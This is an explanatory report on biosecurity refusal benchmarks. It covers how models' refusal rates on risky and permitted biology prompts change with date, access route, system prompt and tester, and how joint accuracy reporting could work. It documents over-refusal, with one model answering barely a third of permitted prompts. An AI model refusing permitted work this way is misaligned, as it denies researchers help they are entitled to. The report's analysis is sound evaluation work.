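While finishing the BioTIER paper, SecureBio retested four models on 2 July with the same prompts and graders. Three had changed considerably within weeks. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two more changes from the autumn.

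| Model | Period in 2026 | Risky prompts refused | Permitted prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | within about 2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | within about 2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% to about 80% | slight rise, to about 99% |
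| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | steady at about 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8's scores hardly changed, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the shifts of 12 points or more in the other models' scores. The Gemini model wrote all of its refusals itself in May, but by July nearly all were blocks by the provider's system, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter around the model. SecureBio also traced the autumn changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to system-level blocks.

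Opus 5.5's result also makes it outdated to claim that over-refusal is a minor problem. In the July paper, the lowest score on permitted prompts was 76.3%. In late October, a newer Claude model answered barely a third of the same prompts, and a week later it answered more than half. Its J rose from about 0.36 to 0.56 in that week. This fits Anthropic's statement in November that it had continued to reduce false positives in its classifiers.

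Changing a filter can alter a model's score on a biology test without affecting the model's ability, as happened to Claude Fable 5. Suppose a test contained questions like BioTIER's permitted prompts, and Opus 5.5 was correct on 90% of those it answered. Its end-to-end score would have been 34% on 29 October and 51% on 5 November. Reports of capability scores should therefore include the test date, because a reader who saw only these two scores might conclude that Anthropic had released a better model.

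### The same model by different routes

A score also needs to be reported with the access route, meaning the service through which the tester reached the model and the filters and instructions that came with it. Weidener and colleagues used Anthropic's own API, as well as OpenRouter and AWS Bedrock, which offer many companies' models. They found that 99.8% of the Anthropic models' refusals had the same stated reason, which referred to safety policy. They argue that their figures describe Anthropic's whole service rather than the trained models inside it.

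Kimi K2.6 is the most puzzling case. It refused 94.6% of RefusalBench prompts, including nine in ten about human proteins, but on BioTIER it refused fewer than 30% of the risky prompts and almost none of the permitted ones. Different prompts or a filter on one of the routes may explain part of the gap, but nobody has tested either explanation.

Refusal rates also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request. In RefusalBench, every model received a short one describing it as a helpful research assistant. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternatives on five models. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by less than 7 percentage points, while those of the other three varied by 27 to 87 points, mostly because one alternative told the model to refuse when in doubt.

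Different testers can measure different refusal rates for the same model, even one whose weights anyone can download. SecureBio found that GPT-oss 120B refused 47.1% of BioTIER's risky prompts, while Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models, reports 61.3% in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI cannot change a downloaded copy, so the 14-point gap probably comes from differences in testing. Reflection ran each prompt three times, while SecureBio ran each ten times, and Reflection used different grading models, including GPT-oss 120B itself.

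### What a joint report would contain

None of these suites checks whether a model's answers are correct. Marshall and colleagues describe BioTIER's results as an upper limit on the dangerous information a model gives out, because some of the answers may be wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts in most of its runs, but this does not show how many of those answers were useful. On the permitted prompts, a confident wrong answer to a student's question counts as a success.

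Partial answers add to the uncertainty. On RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial help with caveats in 64.3% of cases. Weidener and colleagues note that such a response could be a full procedure with a disclaimer or a polite change of subject, and J counts both as answers.

Two invented models show why correctness could change the picture. Each receives 100 risky prompts and 100 benign ones.

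| Result | Weak, permissive model | Strong, cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts answered | 95 | 30 |
| Accuracy on those answers | 20% | 90% |
| Correct answers to risky prompts | 19 | 27 |
| Benign prompts answered | 100 | 90 |
| Accuracy on those answers | 50% | 90% |
| Correct answers to benign prompts | 50 | 81 |
| J | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The cautious model scores far better on J and is more useful to ordinary biologists, but it also gives out more correct dangerous information. Neither a refusal benchmark nor a capability benchmark would show this on its own.

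Combining a refusal rate from one test with an accuracy score from another can't reliably show how often a model gives correct answers to dangerous questions. Reflection's model, Beam, refused 64.6% of BioTIER's risky prompts and scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Multiplying the 35.4% of risky prompts it answered by 61% gives 22%. That would be the share of risky prompts it answered correctly only if Beam were as accurate on the BioTIER prompts it answered as on the pathogen questions, which nobody has checked. Measuring that share requires grading willingness and correctness on the same items.

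Reflection reported refusals separately for World Class Biology, SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge. Beam got 37.9% of all questions right, refused 4.9%, and got 39.8% of the rest right, so its score without refusals would have been between 37.9% and 42.8%. Reflection's report gives only accuracy for the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests.

A fuller report would give the following for each risk level and type of task:

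- the share of items that the model answered fully, answered partly, refused, or left blank for lack of knowledge or a technical fault, with classifier blocks counted separately from refusals that the model wrote
- the accuracy of the answers, with partial answers graded for what they contain and any fallback model's answers kept apart
- the date, access route, system prompt, harness and graders
- results from a safeguards-off variant on the refused items, where the developer can provide them

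Testers could publish all of this for benign biology now. The results would show a laboratory how often it would get a correct answer and how many correct answers safeguards were blocking. BioTIER's permitted prompts would first need answer keys, which its specialists could write.

Risky prompts are harder to grade because experts must write down correct answers to dangerous questions. An attacker could also use a public ranking of the most accurate models to choose one. SecureBio plans to score the quality of answers, and could limit both problems by giving detailed results only to developers and vetted researchers. The public could still see broad totals but would have to trust the grading.
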